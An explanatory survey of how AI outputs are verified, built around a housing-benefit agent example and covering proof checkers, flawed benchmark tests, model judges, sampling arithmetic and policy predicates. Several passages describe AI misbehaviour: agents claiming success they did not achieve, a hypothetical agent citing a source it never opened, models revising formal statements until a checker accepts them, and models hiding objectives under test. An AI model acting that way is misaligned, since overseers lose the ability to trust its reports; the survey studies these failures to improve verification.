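# Verifying AI outputs: correctness, safety, policy compliance, provenance and legitimacy

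## What it means to verify an AI output

Verifying an AI output means checking a specific claim about something an AI system has produced or done. The output may be text, an image, a program or a decision. Increasingly, it is an action by an AI agent, a language model with tools that plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and continues with little supervision. People check outputs for five properties: correctness, safety, compliance with policy, provenance (where the output came from) and legitimacy (whether the decision in it was rightful). The property being checked is the verification target. An output can have four of these properties and lack the fifth, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

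In everyday use, "verify" covers almost any kind of testing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification from assessment. Following the engineering body IEEE, it defines verification as checking whether a system complies with a specific "regulation, requirement, specification, or imposed condition". In the paper's example, finding out what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, because the question is open-ended. Confirming or refuting the claim that the developer trained a given model on a given dataset is verification, and anyone who disputes the result knows exactly which claim to challenge.

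### The parts of a verification

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI agent to handle applications for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. A tenant moving into a new flat sends in her tenancy agreement and payslips. The agent reads them, calculates the award, decides the application and sends her a letter granting 340 euros a month from the first of May.

Verifying that letter requires a claim specific enough to be false, such as "The award is what the benefit formula gives for this tenant's rent and income." "The agent handled the case well" is too vague. The standard is what the output has to match, here the benefit formula. The evidence is the tenancy agreement, the payslips and the letter itself. The verifier is whoever or whatever gives the verdict, perhaps a caseworker with a calculator or a short program that recomputes the award. The verdict can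 be pass, fail or a probability, but it should be undetermined if necessary evidence is missing, for example because a payslip is illegible.

The standard an AI output is checked against can be hard to set. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint, sorts verification schemes by who sets the standard. In ordinary software checking, a person writes the specification and the program has to meet it. With language models, Yin argues, the same kind of system often produces both the reasoning and the list of things to check. An AI housing agent that wrote its own checklist could pass by checking only that a letter went out. A checklist can also miss requirements that nobody wrote into the task. In *Veritas* (2026), a coding agent that writes verifiers looks up rules that the domain's policy imposes but the task text doesn't state. *Statement 27*, an Australian government standard,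 requires agencies to test correctness against metrics they defined beforehand and to have people check the design of the tests.

Kinds of evidence also differ in how well they support a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the finished work of other agents. It separates record evidence (the log of what the agent did) from world evidence (the state of things once the agent has finished). If the task is to send an email, the log of the call to the mail program is record evidence, while the message in the outgoing mail is world evidence. The system sets in advance which kind of evidence each requirement needs, and logs alone cannot satisfy a requirement about the world. It also derives the requirements for the final result from the task description and some facts about the starting state, without using the agent's own account, so that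 the agent cannot reduce the task to what it managed to do.

The system returns one of five verdicts. A result is verified when conclusive evidence shows that every requirement holds, and supported when every requirement holds but some of the evidence is limited. It is partial when nothing has failed but the system cannot check at least one requirement. It is unverified when a check crashes or when the log is the only evidence for the result, and refuted when conclusive evidence contradicts a mandatory requirement. Partial and unverified results are both undetermined, and neither counts as a pass.

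It is less clear how much this helps in practice. Sun and colleagues tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, using 36 sets of agent runs that each mixed successes and failures. Their system ranked a successful run first in 30 sets. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's output, in this case with a bare score) did so in 24 sets with the same underlying model, and in about 28 in its strongest published version. A tie for first counted as a hit if it included a successful run, which probably favors a method with only a few ranks. But 139 of the 180 runs in these sets got a bare score between 0.45 and 0.55, and such a score gives a reader nothing to check.

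An agent's claim that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, does not let agents certify their own work. Instead, a separate verifier with no access to the agent's reasoning checks fresh screenshots for evidence that the intended change occurred and that the fields meant to stay the same did. A second model's check is not automatically independent. Yin counts another language model's answer as external but not independent, because the two models share a failure mode. That seems too strict as a blanket rule, since researchers can measure how much two models' errors overlap, but whoever relies on the second model has the burden of showing that it is independent.

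Sometimes good evidence exists but the verifier cannot access it. *Position* (2026) distinguishes legal sufficiency, which is what counts as evidence under a governance rule, from verification feasibility, which is whether an independent verifier can get the access that evidence requires. For example, an adviser who sees the tenant's letter and payslips but not the agent's log can verify the sum and little else.

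### Five questions about one letter

Checking correctness means asking whether the output is right. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives the usual definition for programs, a relation between inputs and outputs when the program finishes. Suppose the housing agent misreads the tenancy agreement, takes the rent to be 568 euros instead of 586, and then applies the formula correctly. The award is a few euros too low because the agent got a fact wrong. A check of the rule alone would have passed the letter, since the agent applied the rule as written to the facts it had on file. A lawyer might still say that the agent broke the benefit rules as well, because they entitle the tenant to an award based on her real rent, and a tribunal might agree.

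A correct output can still be incomplete. In Yin's example, putting a root back into an equation shows that it is a root, but not whether there are others. Likewise, checking every line of the tenant's calculation would miss an allowance that the agent never considered. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies separately that nuclear declarations are "correct" and that they are "complete".

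Safety concerns the harm an output could do, whether or not the output is correct. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes safety in terms of states that a system must never enter, whatever its goal. In the unsafe version of the case, the award is correct and the letter goes to the address on the application form, as the rules require. But the letter names the flat the tenant is moving to, and she had written on the form that her partner opens her post and must not find out she is leaving. The letter could put her in danger, and no rule in force covers her situation.

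A policy is a written rule, or set of rules, that an output or action must obey, such as a law, a contract, or a company's instructions. (In robotics and machine learning, "policy" also means the program that picks a system's next action.) Suppose the housing office accepts no payslip older than two months, and the agent accepts one that is four months old. The tenant's wage has not changed since then, so the sum is right and nobody is harmed, but the agent has still broken the rule.

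The provenance of an output is what produced it, which sources it drew on, and what anyone changed afterwards. In another version of the letter, the agent cites the tax office's record as its source for the tenant's income, but it never opened that record and instead copied the figure from her application form. The rules allow it to use the form, and the two figures happen to match, so the award is valid, but the letter gives a false account of how the agent reached it.

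A decision is legitimate if the right body made it, on a valid basis and in the right way, and the people it affects can challenge it. Suppose that by law the decision on a tenant's claim belongs to the city's housing committee, which may delegate it to the agent by a vote. The committee never voted, but a manager in the software department switched the agent from drafting decisions to making them. The sum is right, the letter does no harm, and the agent names its true sources and followed every rule for assessing a claim. However, the agent had no power to grant the tenant's award, and someone could later contest it on that ground alone. Legitimacy overlaps with compliance, since rules about who may decide are also rules, and a serious breach of procedure, such as skipping a hearing that the law requires, would make a decision illegitimate as well as non-compliant. A minor breach, such as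 using an out-of-date payslip, would hardly make it illegitimate.

Writers use most of these words differently, and "legitimacy" varies the most. In security papers it tends to mean authorisation, or valid permission for a particular action from someone entitled to give it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of networks in which agents from different organisations work together, treats authorisation as a question of "the legitimacy of action". It also argues for separating authorisation failures, such as an overly broad permission, from information failures, such as a poisoned document, and either can occur without the other. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) similarly separates authorisation from safety. It measures whether agents stay within what their principal, the person or organisation they act for, has permitted, and it counts any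 overstep as a failure whether or not it causes harm.

In political theory, legitimacy means rightful rule, which covers much more than permission. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the sociological sense, in which legitimacy is a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. An accurate and well-behaved system can lack legitimacy in this sense. This sense is a problematic verification target because an opinion survey could establish legitimacy even when a decision came from a body with no power to make it. Rightfulness as defined above does not depend on what people believe, and authorisation is one part of it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification target" differently, to mean the part of a system under inspection: its data, its model, the processes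 around it or the final product.

### Who or what delivers the verdict

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robots. They treat a verifier as a function,

$$(\text{context}, \text{candidate}) \mapsto \text{score},$$

where the context is a set of observations, a goal and perhaps an instruction, and the candidate is anything from a short burst of movement to a whole control program. They sort verifiers by the source of the judgement, which gives four families: human, rule-based and formal, learned, and model-intrinsic. The last of these covers signals that the robot's own model computes anyway, such as its uncertainty about the next action. Wan and colleagues then compare the families on availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how much a high score tells anyone about the task). Credibility falls as availability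 rises, hence the title.

Most of this also applies to the housing office. A program that recomputes the award is a rule-based verifier, and so is a policy engine, which evaluates a machine-readable policy against stated facts and returns permit or deny. Both take little compute, and their results are only as reliable as the rules and facts they are given.

A model judge that checks the letter for dangerous content is a learned verifier. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) divides learned verifiers into classifiers that cover a small set of rules, largely fixed in training, and models that take each rule as plain-language input when the check runs. Sparrow, an early DeepMind system trained on 23 rules, was of the second kind and gave a separate probability of violation for each rule. Model-intrinsic signals also count as learned verifiers,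 but they are the least credible because they describe the model and only indirectly the letter.

Human verifiers are slow and expensive, but for some work there is no substitute yet. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a program can check much of what a software agent writes, but legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment, and a long-range plan has no ground truth to check against. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if a model could check its own work perfectly, the check would establish only correctness, and in high-stakes work someone would still have to understand the content and accept responsibility for its use.

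The four families don't cover who made something or who permitted it. The survey's list of what a robot verifier's score can indicate includes task success, progress, safety, execution quality and human preference, but neither of these. The two questions seldom arise when a robot stacks blocks, but both arise with a benefits letter, and two further kinds of verifier address them.

A cryptographic verifier checks a mathematical relation that nobody can feasibly fake, for example that a digital signature matches a document and a key. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) sketches one for permissions. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it, to link a principal, a request, the circumstances and the policy that the request satisfies. So far this is a proof of concept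 for selected parts of the scheme. Signature checks seem to avoid the trade-off that Wan and colleagues found, since they take little computation and are very hard to fool, but they do so by settling only narrow claims. A valid signature on the tenant's letter shows that a holder of the housing office's key signed that exact text, but the sum in the letter may still be wrong.

An institutional verifier is a body, such as an auditor, regulator or court, whose verdict counts because of its standing, its procedure and the access it can demand. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors with access to non-public information verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company,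 but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Findings would lapse once their assumptions no longer held, because a change to the system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Institutional verifiers examine much besides outputs. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which are arrangements around it, such as an operator's power to override it at any time. An auditor at the housing office, for example, would want to see the committee's vote. A tribunal hearing the tenant's appeal is also an institutional verifier, but the housing office has to act on its verdict.

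## Checking correctness and safety

Even a simple check of the sum in the tenant's letter can go wrong. A caseworker puts the rent and income into the benefit formula and compares the result with the 340 euros. But she has to set up that calculation herself, and if she enters the rent of the tenant's old flat, her result will be right for the wrong home. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) places an artefact between the claim and the verdict. The artefact is what somebody actually runs, such as a formal theorem, a script or a simulation, and the verdict applies only to it. A sound tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. When the work is AI-produced, an AI system often writes the artefact too.

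### Proof checkers

A proof checker takes a statement and a proof, both in a formal language, and checks that every step of the proof follows from the axioms. In the proof checker Lean, a small core called the kernel checks the steps. The result doesn't depend on who or what found the proof. Eigner and colleagues point out that a mistake by the model that searched for the proof can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

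*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a five-week project in which Hickey directed a group of AI agents that built a compiler, the software running on it and a small processor design. He read none of the proofs. Over two weeks in July, the error log for the mathematical part reached number 256, while no incorrect proof entered the record. This is a specialist's account of his own project, and the absence of incorrect proofs follows from the design, since the kernel that checks the proofs cannot accept an incorrect one. The logged errors are more informative, and include stale citations, measurements quoted beyond their scope, and mistakes in the formal statements themselves.

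Someone still has to judge whether a formal statement matches what was intended. Hickey's agents make this easier by restating each result in simpler vocabulary. They also prove in Lean that the original implies the restatement, so someone who reads only the restatement may underestimate what was proved but can't overestimate it.

A correct Lean proof can establish the wrong thing if the Lean version differs from the text it came from. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and according to its repository about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Eigner and colleagues list cases, documented by Bastounis and colleagues, in which Lean correctly checked the formal version but that version didn't match the text. One Lean estimate used m+5 derivatives where the text had m+4. By a Lean convention the greatest lower bound of an empty set is 0, so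 a quantity that doesn't exist can look well defined. If a translator reads "odd" as "prime", the formal statement still compiles.

This happens partly because, if Lean's acceptance is the only measure of success, an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, which it can achieve by changing the theorem. No program can catch every such change. Bastounis and colleagues proved that resolving the ambiguities in a natural-language definition is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

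Eigner and colleagues therefore propose an audit that ends with human judgement. The auditor freezes the wording of the claims before any tool runs, then translates each artefact literally back into a sentence and compares it with the frozen wording. The auditor also changes one assumption or constant at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes where the change should matter, the artefact never used that item. A person decides between readings that the text leaves open, such as whether "the largest value is 0.37" gives an exact or a rounded figure. So far they have taken only two claims, in one small run, through the whole procedure, so the amount of work it would require for 700 manuscripts is unknown.

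### Tests

Few AI outputs come with a proof of correctness. Tests are the usual way to check code. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Passing them doesn't show that the program works on other inputs, and the expected results may be wrong.

Coding benchmarks can contain flawed tests or problem descriptions even after expert review. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug description and the unfixed code, and its fix has to pass tests that it can't read. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found material flaws in the tests or the problem description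 in 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so valid fixes failed on the import. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three while the description mentioned only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. The total of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. But at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, have such flaws.

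A pass on this benchmark can also be misleading. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so each had been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning included a memorized parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. The code may well be correct in such a case, but the pass is poor evidence that the model can solve problems of this kind, which is what people usually infer from it.

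OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Engineers named low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

One way to test a verifier is to run it on work of known quality. *Veritas* does this with the official verifiers of several benchmarks. Starting from a reference solution, the researchers made near-misses, which have one step missing or one value slightly off, and equivalents, which differ harmlessly and should still pass. On the airline and banking tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the official verifier accepted at least one near-miss on 33 of 146 tasks. On 24 others, the right response changes nothing in the database, so an agent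 that did nothing passed the database comparison. On 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the hand-written checks gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece removed. In a third benchmark, the verifier for a data-loading task compared five totals but did not check which customers the transactions belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

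These official verifiers were mostly too lenient, while the ones that AI systems wrote for the same study were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench, even those from *Veritas* accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. At the housing office, a test that is too strict sends correct letters back to a caseworker, who can put things right, while a lenient one lets wrong letters reach tenants.

### Looking at the resulting state

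After an agent acts, a verifier can check what changed. The distinction between record evidence and world evidence applies here, and *Veritas* describes a case where the two differed. In a τ²-bench banking task, a simulated customer asks whether her spending earns her a rebate on her card fee. The agent has to confirm her identity, look at her transactions, answer her, and leave an application for another card in the database. The researchers took a successful run and deleted the call that logs the identity check, along with its result. In the dialogue, the agent still asked for her date of birth and she still gave it.

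A verifier written by an ordinary coding agent passed the altered run because it accepted either a new database record or a conversation in which the agent being checked asked for identity details and the customer supplied them. The verifier that *Veritas* generated accepted only the database record, so it rejected the run, matching the official verdict. This is a single case study and doesn't show how often such errors occur. The researchers had already added a rule that the state overrides the transcript, because earlier generated verifiers had accepted runs whose dialogue contradicted the database.

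Some requirements can't be verified from the database state alone. A row in the verification history shows that the agent logged an identity check, but the caller may still have been an impostor. The database also doesn't record what the agent told the caller about the rebate, so the generated verifiers use the transcript to check requirements like that.

### Model judges

A model judge is the usual verifier for the many outputs that leave no state to inspect and have no formal standard. Its error rate depends heavily on the task. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on web-agent runs with expert labels. When a general-purpose language model labelled a run successful, it was right in 77–89% of cases (its precision), but it identified only 35–65% of the successful runs (its recall). A small model built for such decisions identified 88% of the successful runs, with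 a precision of 65%. All the judges were good at detecting when an agent repeated itself but bad at detecting unwanted side effects. The general-purpose models scored 27–34% on side effects by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, though the sample contained only 19 such cases.

Judges do worse when the agent claims success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well judges separate real successes from failures that an agent had reported as successes. It used AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random real success above a random false one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On τ²-bench, no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification, which the agent had lacked. Judges treated long, complex series of tool calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything. They also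 scored agents that admitted failure lower than agents that failed but claimed success. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its input and instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and injected single faults into correct runs. A mid-sized judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault. These faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean runs, and it must have flagged those just as often. Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which here leaves zero. The judge scored 0.69 on faults of this sort when it was given every step but asked only about the reply, and 1.00 when it was also told to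 check each step. Recall alone therefore proves little, and a judge of agents needs the whole log and an instruction to go through it.

Some judges mostly miss problems, while others mostly raise false alarms. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, 60–65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three of four judges missed human-rights violations more often than they raised false alarms, one of them by about fourteen to one in one setting. The fourth, ChatGPT, raised false alarms more often. Judges can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* tested the judge that scores all 500 tasks of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, by giving it the same input twice at the setting meant to remove randomness. The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and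 accepted numbers 6% off on 40.

An obvious remedy is a panel of judges, but it helps less than the head count suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of frontier judges from different companies have an average correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with known preferences. If $n$ judges have equally correlated errors, with correlation $\rho$, the standard formula for the number of independent judges they are worth is

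$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For six judges and a correlation of 0.42, this gives about 1.9, close to the 1.88 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports for its panel of six. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised the figure to 3.83, because models shared fewer errors across the two groups than within each group. Yin's concern about models checking models can therefore be quantified. A second frontier model adds some evidence, but much less than a second independent judge would.

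### Checking a sample of the claims

Checking everything in a long output may cost too much. Suppose the housing agent also writes reports for the city council, and a reviewer picks a few claims at random from each, passing the report if all of them are true. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what such a pass is worth. Let a report contain $n$ claims, let a bad report contain $f$ false ones, and let the reviewer check $b$. A bad report passes if the sample happens to miss every false claim, which has probability

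$$q = \binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}.$$

If $p$ is the probability beforehand that the report is good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is good once it has passed, the Predictive Value of Pass:

$$\text{PVP} = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose a report is equally likely to be good or bad, a good report has no false claims, and a bad one has two. A reviewer checks five claims at random and passes the report if all five are true. If the report has 10 claims, a bad one passes 22% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that the report is good from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims, a bad report passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises the probability only to 53%. Padding a bad report with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass weaker evidence that a report is good. For a pass to raise the probability above 80% again, the reviewer would have to check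 40 of the 80 claims. Reaching 90% would take 53.

The required PVP depends on the stakes. If accepting a bad report causes a loss $L$ and accepting a good one brings a gain $V$, accepting a report is worthwhile when the PVP is at least $L/(V+L)$. For example, if the loss is four times the gain, the PVP must be at least 80%.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on artificial reports assembled from two fact-checking datasets, and used the datasets' labels as a perfect verifier. The results matched the formula. This mostly confirms the sampling arithmetic, and doesn't show whether real reports contain a small, fixed number of errors. When errors made up 20% of the claims at every length, the PVP fell only from 82% to 76% as reports grew from 10 to 80 claims. Real errors also cluster and differ in importance, and real checkers miss some.

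An even simpler case shows how little a clean sample can raise the chance that a report is free of errors. Suppose each of a report's 100 claims has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. Before any check, the chance that the report has no errors is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If a reviewer checks ten claims and finds no errors, the other 90 are as uncertain as before, so the chance rises only to $0.99^{90}$, or about 40%. The increase is larger if the reviewer doesn't know the error rate, because a clean sample is then also evidence that the rate is low. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the same ten checks raise the chance of an error-free report from 18% to 29%.

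### Safety as a rate

Unlike the correctness of a sum, the safety of an output depends on who receives it. For example, a letter that names a tenant's new flat would be harmless in most households but dangerous if the wrong person opened it, and a verifier couldn't tell which from the wording alone. Checking safety means considering what an output could lead to wherever it may end up, and no one can list all those situations. Testers therefore run the system many times under varied conditions and report how often something harmful happens.

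The resulting rate applies only to the conditions tested, and different tasks or safeguards would give a different rate. Finding no harm in a test is also only limited evidence of safety. If a system does no harm in $N$ independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below about $3/N$. After 3,000 runs without harm, that bound is 1 in 1,000, so an office that sends 100,000 letters a year could still send up to 100 harmful ones. The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones.

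The alternative is to screen each letter as it goes out, and here the rarity of harm causes trouble. Suppose 1 letter in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 99% of harmful letters and 1% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 letters, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged letter is harmful is then

$$\frac{99}{99+999} \approx 9\%.$$

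About ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though most people would describe the detector as 99% accurate. An office that treated each alarm as a finding of harm would therefore usually be wrong. The alarms are still useful, because a caseworker who reads the 1,098 flagged letters will see all but one of the harmful ones.

A second detector of the same quality, run on the flagged letters, would raise the share of true alarms to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first one's. Model judges' errors seldom are independent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, the six frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* provided only as much evidence as 1.96 independent judges would, and they were hardly more accurate than the weaker models.

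### What no verifier can decide

Rates leave some doubt about whether a system is safe, and proof cannot always remove it. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. One such property is never printing the tenant's new address. For any program $M$, one can write a second program that silently runs $M$ and then prints the address if $M$ stops. The second program is safe exactly when $M$ runs forever, so a verifier that could classify every program as safe or unsafe would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

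Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always gives an answer and is right about every program. A verifier can still prove many particular programs safe and return "undetermined" for the rest, which an office could refuse to run. The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory and time. A language model with a fixed maximum length of input and output computes a finite table, which someone could in principle check entry by entry, but the table is far too large for this to be practical.

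Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit that holds even for single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, an output and the policy that governs them as one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies. The theorem is that in any sound formal system, once $n$ is large enough, there is no $x$ for which the system can prove

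$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

Suppose the system could prove statements of the form $K(x) > n$ for arbitrarily large $n$. For any such $n$, a small program could list all proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, and print that $x$. The program needs only a fixed part plus about $\log n$ bits to store $n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$ bits and still prints $x$, which contradicts $K(x) > n$.

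Hasan's theorem does not support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant outputs above a given complexity. The theorem rules out proofs that an output $x$ both complies and has complexity $K(x)$ above $n$, but only because of the claim about complexity. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that $K(x) > n$ is unprovable by itself for large $n$. A verifier can prove compliance without proving anything about complexity. Suppose the rule is that $x$ must end in a zero. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and some of them are arbitrarily complex, yet a verifier can certify every one by checking the last digit. Similarly, a program can evaluate the benefit formula however complex the tenant's file is. Some standards do have true instances that no fixed system can prove, such as "the program in this output never stops",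 but that follows from older results, and complexity is not the cause.

Hasan's practical advice holds despite the objection. He recommends that the producer of an output attach a certificate, a proof that this particular output complies, so that the verifier only has to check it. Checking a proof is often far easier than finding one, just as anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however hard they were to find. The housing agent could attach its calculation, citing the page of the tenancy agreement that each figure came from. However, a certificate covers only one output and can be produced only where a proof exists. It also leaves the gap between claim and artefact, so a proof that the letter contains no threats would not help a tenant whose partner reads it.

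### What behavioural tests can support

Several AI laws and guidelines now call for assurance about a system as a whole. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that current tests cannot provide it. They examined 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and found that such instruments increasingly call for reviewable evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, that it resists the early steps towards loss of control, and that its capacity to cause catastrophe is bounded. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give a model tasks or try to provoke it and observe what it does.

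Their central argument is that a clean record cannot distinguish a model that hides an objective whenever it is under test from a model that has no such objective. The record is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it should not change a regulator's belief about which model it is, however many tests the developer runs. By contrast, more runs can always tighten the limit of $3/N$ above.

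The argument applies to claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for bounds on bias or robustness, and for showing that a model has some capability, since performing a task demonstrates the ability to do it. The argument is strongest when a model conceals perfectly. If a model occasionally slipped, clean results across many varied tests would be some evidence of absence. But a regulator can't tell from a clean record how good the concealment is, so certifying an absence remains difficult.

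Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In work they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These rates are close to the letter detector's, so if 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, about nine in ten alarms would again be false. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside verifiers don't have under current rules. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. For now, they propose adding probes and similar evidence to the voluntary access that some developers already give outside testers, and limiting in law how much a behavioural test may count.

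## Checking policy compliance: from a written rule to a verdict

Compliance is in one respect easier to check than safety, because a written policy states in advance what an output must or must not do. Suppose a housing office has the rule "No refusal before missing documents have been requested and 14 days have passed." A tenant applies for housing benefit without her latest payslip, and the office's AI agent drafts a refusal because it can't work out her income. A person or program must then decide whether the rule allows the letter to be sent.

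### One rule, step by step

The office has to settle which version of the rule applies. Suppose the waiting period increased from 10 to 14 days on 1 March, and the tenant applied on 24 February. The answer may depend on a transitional provision, or on a lawyer's reading if there is none. Whoever writes the check should store the rule's version number with it, so that a reviewer can later compare the refusal with the text that applied at the time.

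Suppose the 14-day version applies. A programmer then has to turn the sentence into a predicate, a condition that is either true or false of a given set of facts. The sentence leaves a good deal open. The 14 days could start when the office sends its request or when the tenant receives it, and they could be calendar days or working days. The rule might cover every refusal or only those based on missing documents. Suppose the office's lawyers decide that the period starts with sending, that calendar days count, that each missing document has its own period, and that the rule covers every refusal. The programmer can then write:

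```
# Rule 12, version 2, in force from 1 March
def refusal_allowed(case, today):
    for doc in case.required_documents:
        if doc.arrived_on is not None:
            continue                     # not missing
        if doc.requested_on is None:
            return DENY                  # never requested
        if days_between(doc.requested_on, today) <= 14:
            return DENY                  # too early
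    return PERMIT
```

The day of sending doesn't count and 14 full days have to pass, so if the office sends its request on 3 March, it may refuse from 18 March. If the programmer had typed `<` instead of `<=`, the program would allow refusals a day early without reporting an error.

The predicate needs four facts: which documents the application requires, when each one arrived, when the office requested each missing one, and today's date. The office should take the arrival dates from the mailroom's register and the request dates from its record of outgoing post, not from the agent's log. If the record of outgoing post is unavailable, nobody can tell whether a request went out, so the verdict should be undetermined.

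The program then evaluates the predicate, and the mail system sends the letter or holds it. This works only if every refusal passes through the check, so telling the agent to run it isn't enough. On 10 March the program blocks the tenant's refusal. If her payslip arrives on 12 March, the predicate will permit the refusal because no document is missing, even though the agent's reason for refusing is gone. A permit means only that this one rule doesn't forbid the letter.

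An office with hundreds of rules can keep them in a policy engine, separate from the agent's code. One such engine, Open Policy Agent, evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. Rego is stateless (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026, *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*), so each decision depends only on the facts submitted with that request. To check the 14-day rule, the office would have to include the date of its earlier letter in the request or use a monitor that keeps the history.

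Language models can also draft predicates. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) describes a framework that uses a model to convert a regulation's provisions into executable code, then fits the code to the facts of a case. A lawyer can inspect the code line by line to see how the model interpreted the regulation. This review is still necessary because a model can misread a time limit such as "14 days" as easily as a programmer can.

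### Objective and subjective rules

Not every rule can be translated this way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule objective if someone can state it as a formal condition and verify it, as with a ban on sending money to a particular account number. It calls a rule subjective if it requires interpretation, as with a ban on sending money to people the user dislikes.

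The 14-day rule is objective under this definition, and "be respectful to applicants" is subjective. A program can check that a letter uses the tenant's name and contains no listed insults, but a letter can pass both checks and still be contemptuous. Either a caseworker or a model judge, which has the error rates described earlier, has to read the letter.

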